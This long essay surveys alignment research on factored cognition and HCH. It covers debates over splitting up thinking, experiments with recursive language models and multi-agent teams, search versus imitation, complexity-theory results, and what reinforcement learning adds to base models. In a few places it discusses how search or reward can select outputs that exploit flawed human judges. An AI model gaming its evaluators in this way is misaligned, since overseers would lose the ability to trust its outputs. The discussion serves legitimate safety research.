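People used the relay as evidence in an argument about whether factored cognition could ever work. In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth published a critique that he described as a rant, harsher than his considered view. He thought anyone who had worked at a company with more than a dozen people would know that people are bad at dividing up thinking. He argued that most people in bureaucracies are decent and want to help, so replacing them with well-meaning copies wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that good coordinators and clean boundaries between people's jobs are scarce.

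Wentworth gave the example of a business owner and a lawyer drawing up a contract together. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth would expect a much better contract from an owner who was also an expert in contracts. He had seen the same thing with product designers and engineers. People have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries, but he knew of no general solution.

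He had also heard from a participant that the relay's notes were mostly useless, and that problems got solved when one player ignored the notes and worked out the whole answer in a single turn. If so, even the successes are poor evidence that splitting problems up works. In at least one case, though, the organisers' own records show players quickly building on each other's work and reaching the right answer.

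One commenter replied that groups plainly achieve things individuals can't, often by having different people work on different parts. The commenter said that among start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator, a company's value when its investors cash out rises roughly in line with its number of employees. Wentworth answered that success often leads to hiring, and that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. His more important point was that 100 people can do more than one person simply because they have 100 times as many hours. Factored cognition also requires that nobody does a very large part of the work, which isn't a requirement for companies.

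Another commenter guessed, based mostly on experience with programming projects, that a team's output grows with the square root of its size, so 100 people achieve ten times as much as one. Nobody knows whether this holds for much larger groups, let alone for copies of one person. If it does, the tree of 1.1 billion person-days described earlier would achieve what one person could in about 33,000 days, or 91 years, instead of 3 million years. That would still be impressive, but it wouldn't match very powerful AI systems.

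Both sides accept that some problems divide well. Wentworth's examples are production lines and markets for interchangeable products, and he was much more hopeful about mathematics than about anything that involves the real world. He objects that the tree also has to divide the sub-problems, and then their sub-problems. One sub-problem that people can't divide may ruin the answer.

### Are copies better colleagues?

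Wei Dai thought Wentworth was too quick to reason from companies to HCH. Economists usually attribute the inefficiency of organisations to their members' different interests, and in their models most of it disappears if everyone wants the same thing. Copies of one person have much less reason than employees to exaggerate their own contributions, for example. Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal, and they still had plenty of coordination problems.

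A commenter supported Wentworth with a story about a shared house early in the pandemic. The residents trusted each other, but spent hours each week negotiating what everyone was allowed to do. They then agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they paid the house $1 for each one-in-a-million chance of catching Covid. They spent less time negotiating because they could see from the price what a risk cost the others, which they hadn't been able to learn just by being honest with each other. Dai agreed that working out such costs takes effort, but pointed out that HCH has an unlimited supply of free labour for it.

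Rohin Shah added that copies can share one set of working methods. A company has to train each new employee in a complicated procedure, but developers could prepare a single model once and use it throughout the tree. Wentworth accepted this and said that if the scheme depends on such methods, testing them on people should be a high priority. He was not persuaded that the tree's size would help, since bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

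Shah, who took factored cognition seriously, had predicted much of the relay's failure before anyone played. He expected one hard puzzle to take more than 50 times as long by relay as it would take him alone, and thought a player who ignored the earlier notes might solve an easier one. He also said he would have been more optimistic if turns had lasted 30 minutes.

One defender of the idea accepted that iterated amplification might work even if participants in experiments never solved the hardest exercise in a textbook. This is consistent, because HCH has vastly more labour than any group of volunteers. But it also means that failures with volunteers are only weak evidence against the idea, and that supporters need some other way to show that it works. The most useful evidence would be results that improve steadily as labour increases, which neither experiment measured.

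### The colleague who has left the room

Another objection concerns knowledge that people bring up without being asked. A commenter gave the example of a programmer who believes that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac. That isn't always true, but the programmer can safely rely on it because they remember exceptions when they come up, such as a file path that only works on one system. Similarly, if someone in a meeting suggests an idea that a colleague tried last week without success, the colleague speaks up.

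In factored cognition, the commenter said, the colleague presents a report and leaves before anyone suggests the idea. Suppose a copy in the road-safety tree reads the town's accident records and notices that one of the two dangerous roads will close next year. If it was asked only where people had died, its answer may leave this out, and the first copy may recommend new lights for a road that is about to close, even though no copy made a mistake in answering its question.

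Strong HCH helps somewhat, because a copy can send follow-up messages to another copy that still remembers the records. But the first copy has to suspect there is something to ask. Copies could also include in each answer anything else they noticed, though whoever reads ten such answers would have less time to think.

Another commenter described the same difficulty in engineering teams of about ten people. Members had to keep explaining things to each other until their knowledge overlapped heavily, because the best solution to a problem with a laser might be a different algorithm or a change to the customer's requirements. The commenter expected such a project to collapse if 100 people replaced the ten and each spent a tenth as long on it. If this is right, splitting will work when people know in advance which facts matter, and will fail when they can find this out only by considering everything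 together.

### A model that calls itself

Researchers can run thousands of copies of a language model for a few dollars, so they can afford larger tests. In Christiano and colleagues' 2018 toy tasks, a hand-written program split the problems and a model learned the answers by imitation. Ought later released software for writing programs that combine many calls to a language model.

Recursive language models are closer to HCH because the model decides for itself how to split a task. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, wanted models to handle texts too long to read at once. Their system stores the text in a programming environment and tells the model only a few things about it, such as its length and how it begins. The model then works in a loop:

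```
RECURSIVE MODEL(text):
    store the text as a variable
    tell the model the text's length and first few words
    until the model has set a final answer:
        the model writes some code
        run the code, which may look at parts of the text
            or call RECURSIVE MODEL on them
        show the model the start of whatever the code printed
    return the final answer
```

The stored text works much like the pointers in Ought's scheme, but the model can also write a program that calls a copy of the model on every line of the text, whereas a person would have to write out each sub-question. A limit on depth ends the recursion. At depth 0 the model can run code but can't call other models, at depth 1 it can call ordinary models, and at greater depths it can call recursive ones.

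Zhang and colleagues tested the system on several kinds of long text. In OOLONG, the model must assign a category to each of many short questions and then add up the results. In OOLONG-Pairs, it must compare nearly every pair of entries. The scores below are out of 100. The recursive GPT-5 system used the smaller GPT-5-mini for its sub-calls.

| Method | OOLONG, GPT-5 | Pairs, GPT-5 | OOLONG, Qwen3-Coder | Pairs, Qwen3-Coder |
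|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the whole text | 44 | 0.1 | 36 | 0.1 |
| Depth 0 | 36 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Depth 1 | 56 | 58 | 48 | 23.1 |
| Depth 2 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26 | 19 |
| Depth 3 | 58 | 76 | 32 | 21.1 |

On the pairs task, more than half of GPT-5's improvement came from running code over the text, before any copy consulted another. Deeper recursion then raised the score from 58 to 76 and the average cost from 33 to 39 cents per question. Factored cognition predicts this kind of improvement, though the test has only 20 questions. Qwen3-Coder did worse on both tasks at depths 2 and 3 than at depth 1. It often made errors in its code, and so did its sub-calls when they wrote code.

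*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the core experiments with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and also found problems with deeper recursion. The models made redundant sub-calls, took far longer and used many more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). So extra levels help only if the model at each level can use them well enough.

### Who finds the split?

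Another test by Zhang and colleagues shows how much depends on the way a model divides a problem. They tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a benchmark of long reasoning problems whose parts depend on each other. GPT-5.2 worked directly, as a recursive model, and as a recursive model with hints from the researchers on how to split the problems.

| Problems solved | GPT-5.2 alone | Recursive, own splits | Recursive, with hints |
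|---|---|---|---|
| All | 38.7% | 50.6% | 65.6% |
| Mathematics | 26% | 5.6% | 32% |
| Chemistry | 37% | 50% | 52% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11% | 46% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93% | 99% |

In mathematics and computer science, the recursive model did much worse than the same model on its own until people gave it hints about how to split the problems. With the hints, it beat the unaided model in every subject. Some of that gain, perhaps most of it in chess, may come from its ability to run programs. But the hints changed only how it split the problems, and they raised its mathematics score almost sixfold. Finding a good split was the harder part of the task for this model, as it was for the players in the relay.

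Models can learn to split problems up better. Zhang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B to imitate 1,000 filtered runs by the much larger Qwen3-Coder. Qwen3-8B's scores as a recursive model rose by a median of 28%, although the training tasks were unrelated to the tests. They also used reinforcement learning to train a model with 4 billion parameters to find and reproduce repeated passages in a long text. It was trained on texts of 64,000 tokens and then did well on texts of a million.

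Recursive language models can now split problems by following a prompt, by imitating examples, or by learning from reward. None of these systems generates many complete answers and returns the one with the highest score. But filtering the training runs is a mild form of selection, and reinforcement learning rewards whichever splits lead to correct answers. In the reinforcement learning experiment, a program could check the answers exactly, so the model could not earn reward by exploiting a flawed judge. A system that learned to split questions about road safety in the same way would need somebody to rate its answers.

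*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a form of learned recursion even closer to HCH. The model keeps a stack of separate contexts and has access only to the top one. When it reaches a sub-problem, it opens a new context and either solves the sub-problem there or splits it again. It then passes only the answer back to the context below and discards the rest of its work on the sub-problem.

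### A million steps without a mistake

The largest decomposition in these experiments has more than a million parts. Meyerson and colleagues applied their voting rule, described earlier, to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. Reasoning models that wrote out the whole solution had failed beyond about six disks.

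Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Each call received the general strategy, the last move and the current position of the disks, and had to return the next move and the new position. The system accepted a move only once it led by three votes, and it threw away replies that were too long or badly formatted. With these rules, it completed the puzzle without a mistake.

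Their analysis also explains why they made the parts so small. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, and each call has to make m moves in a row. The whole reply is right with probability pᵐ, so longer replies rarely match the correct one. For large tasks, the cost of reaching a given reliability is roughly proportional to

s · ln s / pᵐ

where s is the total number of moves. If p is 99%, giving each call 100 moves instead of one makes the task about 2.7 times as expensive. Giving each call 1,000 moves makes it about 23,000 times as expensive. With one move per call, by contrast, doubling the length of the task only slightly more than doubles the cost.

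People worked out the full decomposition and put the strategy into every prompt. Meyerson and colleagues say they were testing whether models can carry out clear instructions, not whether they can have insights. An ordinary computer program solves the puzzle easily. The experiment is strong evidence that a long chain of small steps can succeed, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone can find such steps for a hard question.

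The system generated several candidates for each move, but it kept the most common one instead of the one that looked best to a judge. An answer that appears once in 1,000 samples won't be chosen, however impressive it looks. Voting avoids the problem with best-of-n in this way, as long as the correct answer is the most common one. The model's mistakes were mostly independent. When it answered the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, it got none of them wrong both times. One step in the full run still needed 18 rounds of voting, and the researchers couldn't see why some steps were so much harder than others.

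Meyerson and colleagues also tried letting models decide how to split up the multiplication of large numbers. Some calls proposed ways to break a task into two simpler ones, and others voted on the proposals. The early results were promising. But this method reintroduces a search, over decompositions instead of answers, with models as the judges. They could vote for a proposal that looks sensible but leaves out something important, much as judges in Ought's experiment overlooked missing evidence.

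### One agent or many, with the same computing

A team of models usually does more computing than one model, so a fair test has to limit both to the same amount. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking*, set the same limit on reasoning tokens for a single model as for a whole team. The questions required several linked facts, such as where a person was born and then something about that place. The team most like HCH had a planner that split the question into separate parts, workers that answered them in parallel, and a final model that combined the answers. Another team passed the work along a sequence, like the relay. In a third, several workers each answered the whole question and a judge chose the best answer, which is a search over answers.

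| Limit on reasoning tokens | One model | Parallel parts | Sequence | Judge picks an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 32.2% | 36.4% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 36.9% | 37.9% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 39.9% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

These are average accuracies over four models and two sets of questions. At 100 tokens, no method has room for useful reasoning. Above that, the single model did better on average than all three teams. The models were prompted to plan the splits but not trained to do it, so better planners might have narrowed the gap.

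Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect this result. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single model can see, and M the messages that a team writes after reading it. Since the messages come from C, they can't contain more information about Y than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much you learn about one thing by knowing another. A model that made perfect use of everything it saw could always do at least as well as one that saw only the messages.

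HCH is meant for cases where this assumption fails, because one person can't absorb everything relevant in a day. Tran and Kiela also tested this by corrupting the text. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single model was still ahead, but at 70% the sequence did better. Splitting helped most when the text was misleading, and random deletions and irrelevant extra sentences didn't produce the same clear reversal.

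The mistakes differed as well. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash alone was right 124 times when the sequence was wrong, and the reverse happened 72 times. The sequence considered about twice as many people, places and other candidates. This sometimes led it to an answer the single model had missed, but it also drifted away from the question, and in 23 cases it found the right answer but didn't return it.

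*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on longer tool-using tasks, such as browsing the web or repairing software. It tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and teams with matched amounts of computing. On financial analysis, which divides easily, a team with a central coordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent. On a planning game in which each step constrains the next, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. These results fit the view, which both Wentworth and his critics had accepted, that some problems divide well and others don't.

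Kim and colleagues also found that teams of agents working independently, with nobody checking them, amplified errors 17-fold. A central coordinator that checked their work reduced this to about fourfold. Teams stopped helping once a single agent succeeded at a task more than about 45% of the time, because the overhead of coordination outweighed what was left to gain. If that pattern holds for stronger models, splitting will help only on tasks that are still hard for one model.

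Many reported gains from teams of models come from repeated attempts. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies, mostly of debate and similar methods in which several models discuss the same question. Of 123 comparisons in which a team beat one model's single answer, 53 showed no advantage once the single model could answer several times and combine the results, for example by majority vote. In one study by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67% of the time and a debate among five agents 71.5%, but a vote among five separate answers reached 74.7%.

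This is less damaging to HCH than it sounds, because debaters who all read the same question have nothing new to tell each other. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that discussion can add information only if the agents start with different evidence. The value of each piece of evidence may not be obvious until someone combines them. Suppose three workers each see one fair coin, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. One or two coins reveal nothing about the answer, but all three settle it. The workers can therefore answer the question if they each report their coin, but not if they report only what it implies about the answer. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested agents that had different parts of the evidence, their debate still scored below chance.

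All these comparisons hold the amount of computing fixed, which suits a developer deciding how to spend a budget. For factored cognition, though, splitting can be wasteful as long as larger budgets keep producing better answers after a single model has stopped improving. There is a hint of this in Tran and Kiela's figures, where the team with parallel parts improved by 3 percentage points between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens and the single model by less than 1. But the team was still behind, and a tenfold increase in budget is a very small step towards a tree with a billion members.

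## What is lost by giving up search?

A person in HCH has to know how to approach a question, or work out an approach with help from copies who know no more. A search needs only candidate answers and a way to test them. Search may therefore solve some problems that an HCH tree can't solve without it. Wei Dai's example was code-breaking.

### Breaking a code

Anyone who designs an encryption scheme should try to break it before relying on it. Dai argued that under imitative amplification, the overseer would have to know how to build a tree that looks for attacks. This seems to require an expert code-breaker, and even an expert's tree would find only known kinds of attack unless the expert also knew how to use the tree to invent new ones. If training rewards success instead, the overseer only has to recognise an attack that works.

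Christiano replied that a tree of imitators could copy reinforcement learning directly, at roughly the same computing cost. A copy asked to find an attack would do the following:

1. Ask another copy to find an attack.
2. Ask a second copy to find an attack.
3. Generate one candidate attack at random.
4. Evaluate all three and return the best.

A tree with d levels compares 2^d − 1 random candidates this way, so a 20-level tree compares about a million. If one random candidate in a million works, the tree succeeds 65% of the time, and its members only need to know how to test an attack.

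Christiano considered this way of splitting the task as dangerous as reinforcement learning, and wanted a safer one. He saw no reason why finding a safer way should take an expert code-breaker. But he accepted that some problems have no structure to exploit and can only be solved by trial and error. For those problems, the tree would need a safe way to generate or evaluate candidates, as would reinforcement learning. How much is lost by giving up search depends on how common such problems are.

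AI systems can now find new cryptographic attacks themselves. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. The model Claude Mythos Preview reduced the estimated computation needed to recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Finding the attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

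Several copies of the model reviewed the research literature, reasoned about the mathematics and ran experiments. Earlier researchers had proved that an attack would be possible if somebody could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's underlying structure. One copy dismissed the idea as infeasible, but another made it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. The person in charge was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

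This supports Christiano's view that the overseer doesn't need to be an expert, and that even a hard code-breaking problem may have structure that reasoning can find. It doesn't show that imitation would have been enough, because Claude's developers also use reinforcement learning, and the copies of Claude proposed and rejected many ideas, which is a kind of search.

Recognising a successful attack can also be harder than Dai's example suggests. Claude improved the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, by a factor of 200 to 800. Nobody can run this attack, because it requires encrypting 2^105 chosen messages. Claude found the method in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to verify because people could run it. A system rewarded for attacks that merely look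 correct would again be scored by a flawed judge.

### What a tree of simple workers can compute

Dai's distinction between finding an attack and recognising one has a counterpart in complexity theory, which classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with their size. A computer can solve a problem in the class P in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem in NP, it can check a proposed solution that quickly, though finding one may take far longer. In the debate paper behind ESRogs's post, Irving, Christiano and Amodei compare supervised learning to P, because people have to produce the answers, and reinforcement learning to NP, because people only have to check them.

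A tree can go beyond both, even if nobody in it does anything difficult. Consider a formula of the form

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … φ(x₁, x₂, x₃, …)

Each x is either true or false, ∃ means "there is a value of", and ∀ means "for every value of". The question of who wins a game has the same form: I have a move such that, for every reply, I have another move, and so on until I win. A tree can settle such a formula with two sub-questions for each variable:

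```
DECIDE(formula, values chosen so far):
    if every variable has a value:
        work out whether φ is true and return the answer
    a = DECIDE(formula, values so far, next variable true)
    b = DECIDE(formula, values so far, next variable false)
    if the next variable has ∃: return yes if a or b is yes
    if the next variable has ∀: return yes if a and b are both yes
```

To evaluate the formula "for every x there is a y different from x", the first copy asks about the case where x is true and the case where x is false. In each case, the copy below finds a value of y that works, so both replies are yes and the formula is true. With the order reversed, "there is a y different from every x" is false, because each choice of y fails for one value of x.

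With 40 variables, the bottom level has 2^40 copies, or about 10^12, and each checks one combination of values. A computer can quickly translate any problem in PSPACE into such a formula. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

The tree gets this power by going through every combination. Every known method takes an enormous number of steps on the hardest formulas, and the proof no longer applies if the people in the tree aren't allowed to enumerate cases. Trying "true" and "false" for a single variable is harmless, because neither value can mislead anyone. But 40 such values can encode eight letters of text, and if φ means "a person approves of this text", the same procedure searches for whatever text wins approval.

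Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* reached PSPACE in a different way in 2020. Each copy receives a description of a computer's memory, runs one step of a program, and asks the next copy to continue. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* extends this to memories too large to fit in a message. A copy asks what one memory cell contains at one step, which depends on a few cells at the previous step. With pointers, strong HCH can solve every problem that some program is guaranteed to solve eventually. These copies don't compare candidates, but they run arbitrary programs, which Hubinger wanted to tell people in HCH not to do.

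So each proof relies on a strategy that a safe tree might have to avoid. We can't tell from the theorems whether a safe tree would be weak, because the questions people care about may be much easier than the hardest formulas.

Commenters on Hubinger's post also questioned how much the theorems tell us about real machines. Complexity classes describe how the work grows as a problem gets larger, but a person can only do a limited amount of work. One commenter pointed out that a person can solve a tiny example of a problem that is hard in general, but can't multiply a trillion numbers, even though multiplication is in P. A computer that checks a billion combinations a second would finish the 40-variable formula in 18 minutes, but would need 40 trillion years for 100 variables. Another commenter argued that if no physical machine can reach the ideal behaviour in these proofs, then safety arguments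 based on that behaviour don't show that anything developers could build is safe. The reply was that developers would need guarantees that hold even when a machine falls short of the ideal.

### Knowledge that nobody can put into words

A person can follow every step of these proofs, but a neural network can use patterns that nobody could write down as steps. Christiano regarded this as one of the hardest problems for amplification.

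He calls information accessible if people can check it, or if a model trained on things they can check would also report it correctly, and inaccessible otherwise. For instance, developers can train a model to predict what Alice will say next and compare its predictions with what she says. The model may represent what Alice is thinking because this helps it predict her words, but nobody can check a report of her thoughts. Rewarding plausible reports doesn't solve the problem, since the model could learn to give whatever answer its trainers find most believable.

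Intuition can be inaccessible in the same way. An engineer may be sure that some code will be hard to maintain but unable to give much reason beyond a good record of similar judgements. A powerful model may have many such intuitions, some involving concepts that no human has. As Demski explains in *Recursive Quantilizers II*, a safe HCH could never use those concepts, because every step in the tree is supposed to make sense to a person. If a model trained to imitate HCH did use them, that would be a sign training had gone wrong.

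Christiano's concern was that a system able to use this knowledge would outcompete one that couldn't. He compared the system that couldn't use it to a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on easily measured figures. Such a company would use up its customers' goodwill and let its code decay, because neither appears in the figures. He didn't think it very plausible that amplification or debate could solve alignment on its own, since each would eventually need knowledge that it never produces.

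About a month later he proposed a remedy, learning the human prior, also called imitative generalisation. A prior is a set of starting beliefs about which explanations are plausible. *Notes on Learning the Prior* traces the proposal to Christiano's view that neural networks have the wrong prior, one that doesn't capture human beliefs. A network may therefore fit past data well but handle new cases in ways people would reject.

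Suppose the past data D consists of questions x with known answers y. Instead of fitting a network directly to the answers, developers look for background notes, Z, that would help a person predict them. They choose the Z that maximises

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

Here Prior(Z) is how plausible a person finds the notes before seeing the data, and P(y | x, Z) is the probability that a person who accepts the notes would assign to the correct answer. The sum covers all past questions. A network learns to predict these human judgements, so people don't have to make billions of them. New predictions are based on what a person would conclude from the best notes.

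For example, one set of notes might link road accidents to rain, and another to the phase of the moon. Suppose people give the rain notes a prior of 10% and the moon notes one in a million. If people then give each correct answer a probability of 60% using the rain notes and 70% using the moon notes, the moon notes score higher overall after 75 cases. A strange idea can therefore be chosen if it predicts well enough, and people can read it before they use it.

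The notes for a hard subject might fill a library. People would then need amplification or debate to consult them, and a second network would produce each page on request. Christiano later said that to compete with an ordinary network, the notes might have to be about as large as that network's weights and look a lot like them. It is unclear how a person could reason about such notes.

The proposal also brings back search. It selects the highest-scoring notes from a vast number of possibilities, much like Hubinger's suggestion of multiplying HCH's judgement of a hypothesis by its fit to the data. Part of the score is based on known answers, which a note can't change. But people judge how plausible the notes are, possibly with a model's help, and the search could select notes that exploit mistakes in those judgements.

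Demski proposed recursive quantilization as an alternative. He argued that if its judges still rejected the use of some inaccessible information after many rounds of improvement, no robustly aligned method could use that information either. The argument is persuasive if "robustly aligned" means that every method of reasoning must ultimately have human approval. But people can approve of a method without understanding it, as they do when they trust a forecaster with a long record of success. How much information the argument rules out therefore depends on what the judges accept as grounds for trust. Real judges might also reject useful reasoning because they hadn't improved enough, and a less cautious developer could still use that reasoning. A reviewer of Christiano's idea was more pessimistic and expected any way of accessing such information to make the system either less safe or less capable.

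### What reward adds to an imitator

Developers first train a language model to predict text, most of it written by people, which is a form of imitation. Many then train it further with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers can compare the model before and after this stage to see whether reward has added new abilities or only made existing ones more reliable.

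The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their reinforcement-trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

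A model could do this if reward made likely solutions more likely and eliminated rare ones. Consider two problems with these made-up success rates.

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, one attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Problem B, one attempt | 1% | 0% |
| Average, one attempt | 5.5% | 45% |
| Average, 256 attempts | 96% | 50% |

A wrong argument can end in the right number, which could inflate the base model's score, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. The base model had solved 25 of the hardest questions in a set of school mathematics problems, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one valid argument. In these experiments, training a model to imitate a stronger one (distillation) expanded the range of problems it could solve, while training it with reward did not.

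Later work mostly supports this picture. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the models they started from, which could already reason at length. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit or from being right more often. Problems that only the trained model could solve added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, 3.5% still counted as new when Yang drew more samples or read the solutions.

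Small changes can also produce much of the gain from training. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) recovered 90.5% of the gain in a base model by using the trained model's choice of token at about 4% of positions. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that fixing only the first two tokens of an answer could bring a base model close to its trained counterpart. In both cases, the base model largely had the ability already and needed to be steered towards using it.

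The best evidence on the other side comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). Sun and colleagues based their puzzles on an old game about sorting robots and invented a programming language for them. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each, and rewarding only complete solutions taught it nothing. The researchers then gave it partial credit for each test its program passed, before switching back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more training steps it solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

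Given 12,800 failed attempts, the model's chance of success was probably below about 0.02% per attempt, though it may not have been zero. Any text has some chance of appearing, so whether an ability is new or was just very rare is partly a matter of definition. But a solution that appears once in 10 million attempts is useless to most people, and training made the model succeed reliably.

The partial credit mattered because of how the training method works. It gives each attempt an advantage of

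(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If every attempt at a problem fails, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used imitation to get around this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems that the model could barely solve, if at all, trained it on a teacher's solutions, and then used reinforcement learning. Across five models, success within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

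Reward can also teach a model to combine skills it already has. According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning helped models learn combinations they hadn't seen, while Qin and colleagues found that it mainly made models better at carrying out solutions they already knew how to plan. Those models hit a "coverage wall" on less familiar problems because their planning was weak. In *OMEGA* (2025), training sharply raised success on some individual mathematical skills, but results stayed near zero in most settings that required a new strategy. Similarly, Sun and colleagues' model did much better on harder puzzles and new combinations than on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

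This evidence is mildly encouraging for HCH, because a tree depends most on its members' planning, and the reward in these experiments improved planning less than execution. Reinforcement learning can also add little after training on good demonstrations. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained a model to diagnose faults in AI training runs. Imitating 1,200 worked examples raised its score on the harder problems from 0.31 to 0.79. Further reinforcement learning made no detectable difference on familiar kinds of problem and added a third of a percentage point on unfamiliar ones.

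But reliability is a large part of ability. A base model that succeeds once in 256 attempts is useful only if something can pick out the success, and sampling 256 answers to pick one is itself a search. A developer who gives up both forms of search gets the 5.5% in the table instead of the 45%, unless splitting the problem or voting can make up the difference. The comparisons also use fairly small models, so they may not apply to the models that now solve open research problems, which have probably had much more reinforcement learning.

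### If nobody had ever played Go

Games are the clearest case where a system trained on reward can surpass anything people have demonstrated. If nobody had ever played Go, an imitator would have no games to copy, but AlphaZero could still become superhuman by playing against itself.

Imitation can still be useful as a training method. AlphaGo Zero's network learned by imitating the program's own search, which supplied the new strategies. Without that search, the network would have had nothing better than its own play to learn from.

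HCH could try to replace the search with a tree of people who know only the rules and work backwards from finished games. But a game lasts around 200 moves, so even with ten sensible choices at each turn the tree would have 10^200 endings. A tree that stopped earlier would need people who could judge unfinished positions, and nobody in it would have the experience. They might work out some principles of good play by reasoning, but they couldn't test them over millions of games, as AlphaZero can.

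Moves in Go can also be checked reliably against the final score. Irving, Christiano and Amodei point out that a novice who can't evaluate a champion's move can watch two strong programs play on from it and see who wins. AlphaZero's search is therefore much less dangerous than a search for the road-safety plan that people like best, because there is no final score to correct people's mistakes about the plans.

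Participants in a forum discussion about imitation disagreed about whether an imitator could learn to improve as AlphaZero does. One proposed training AlphaZero on chess until it reached a grandmaster's rating of 2500, then training a second network on records of AlphaZero's whole development. The test was whether the second network, with its weights fixed, could continue improving to 3500. The participant was confident that it couldn't, and expected the same of a network that imitated a person learning a new subject over months. Another thought it could if it had a way to play practice games and played about as many as AlphaZero does. A third described how a language model might write out positions, look a few moves ahead and revise its estimates, although this method would also update the model's weights.

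Nobody in the discussion had run the test. If the sceptic is right, distillation by imitation can preserve what an amplified system knows at one moment but not its ability to keep learning. Each new round of amplification would then have to supply that ability again.
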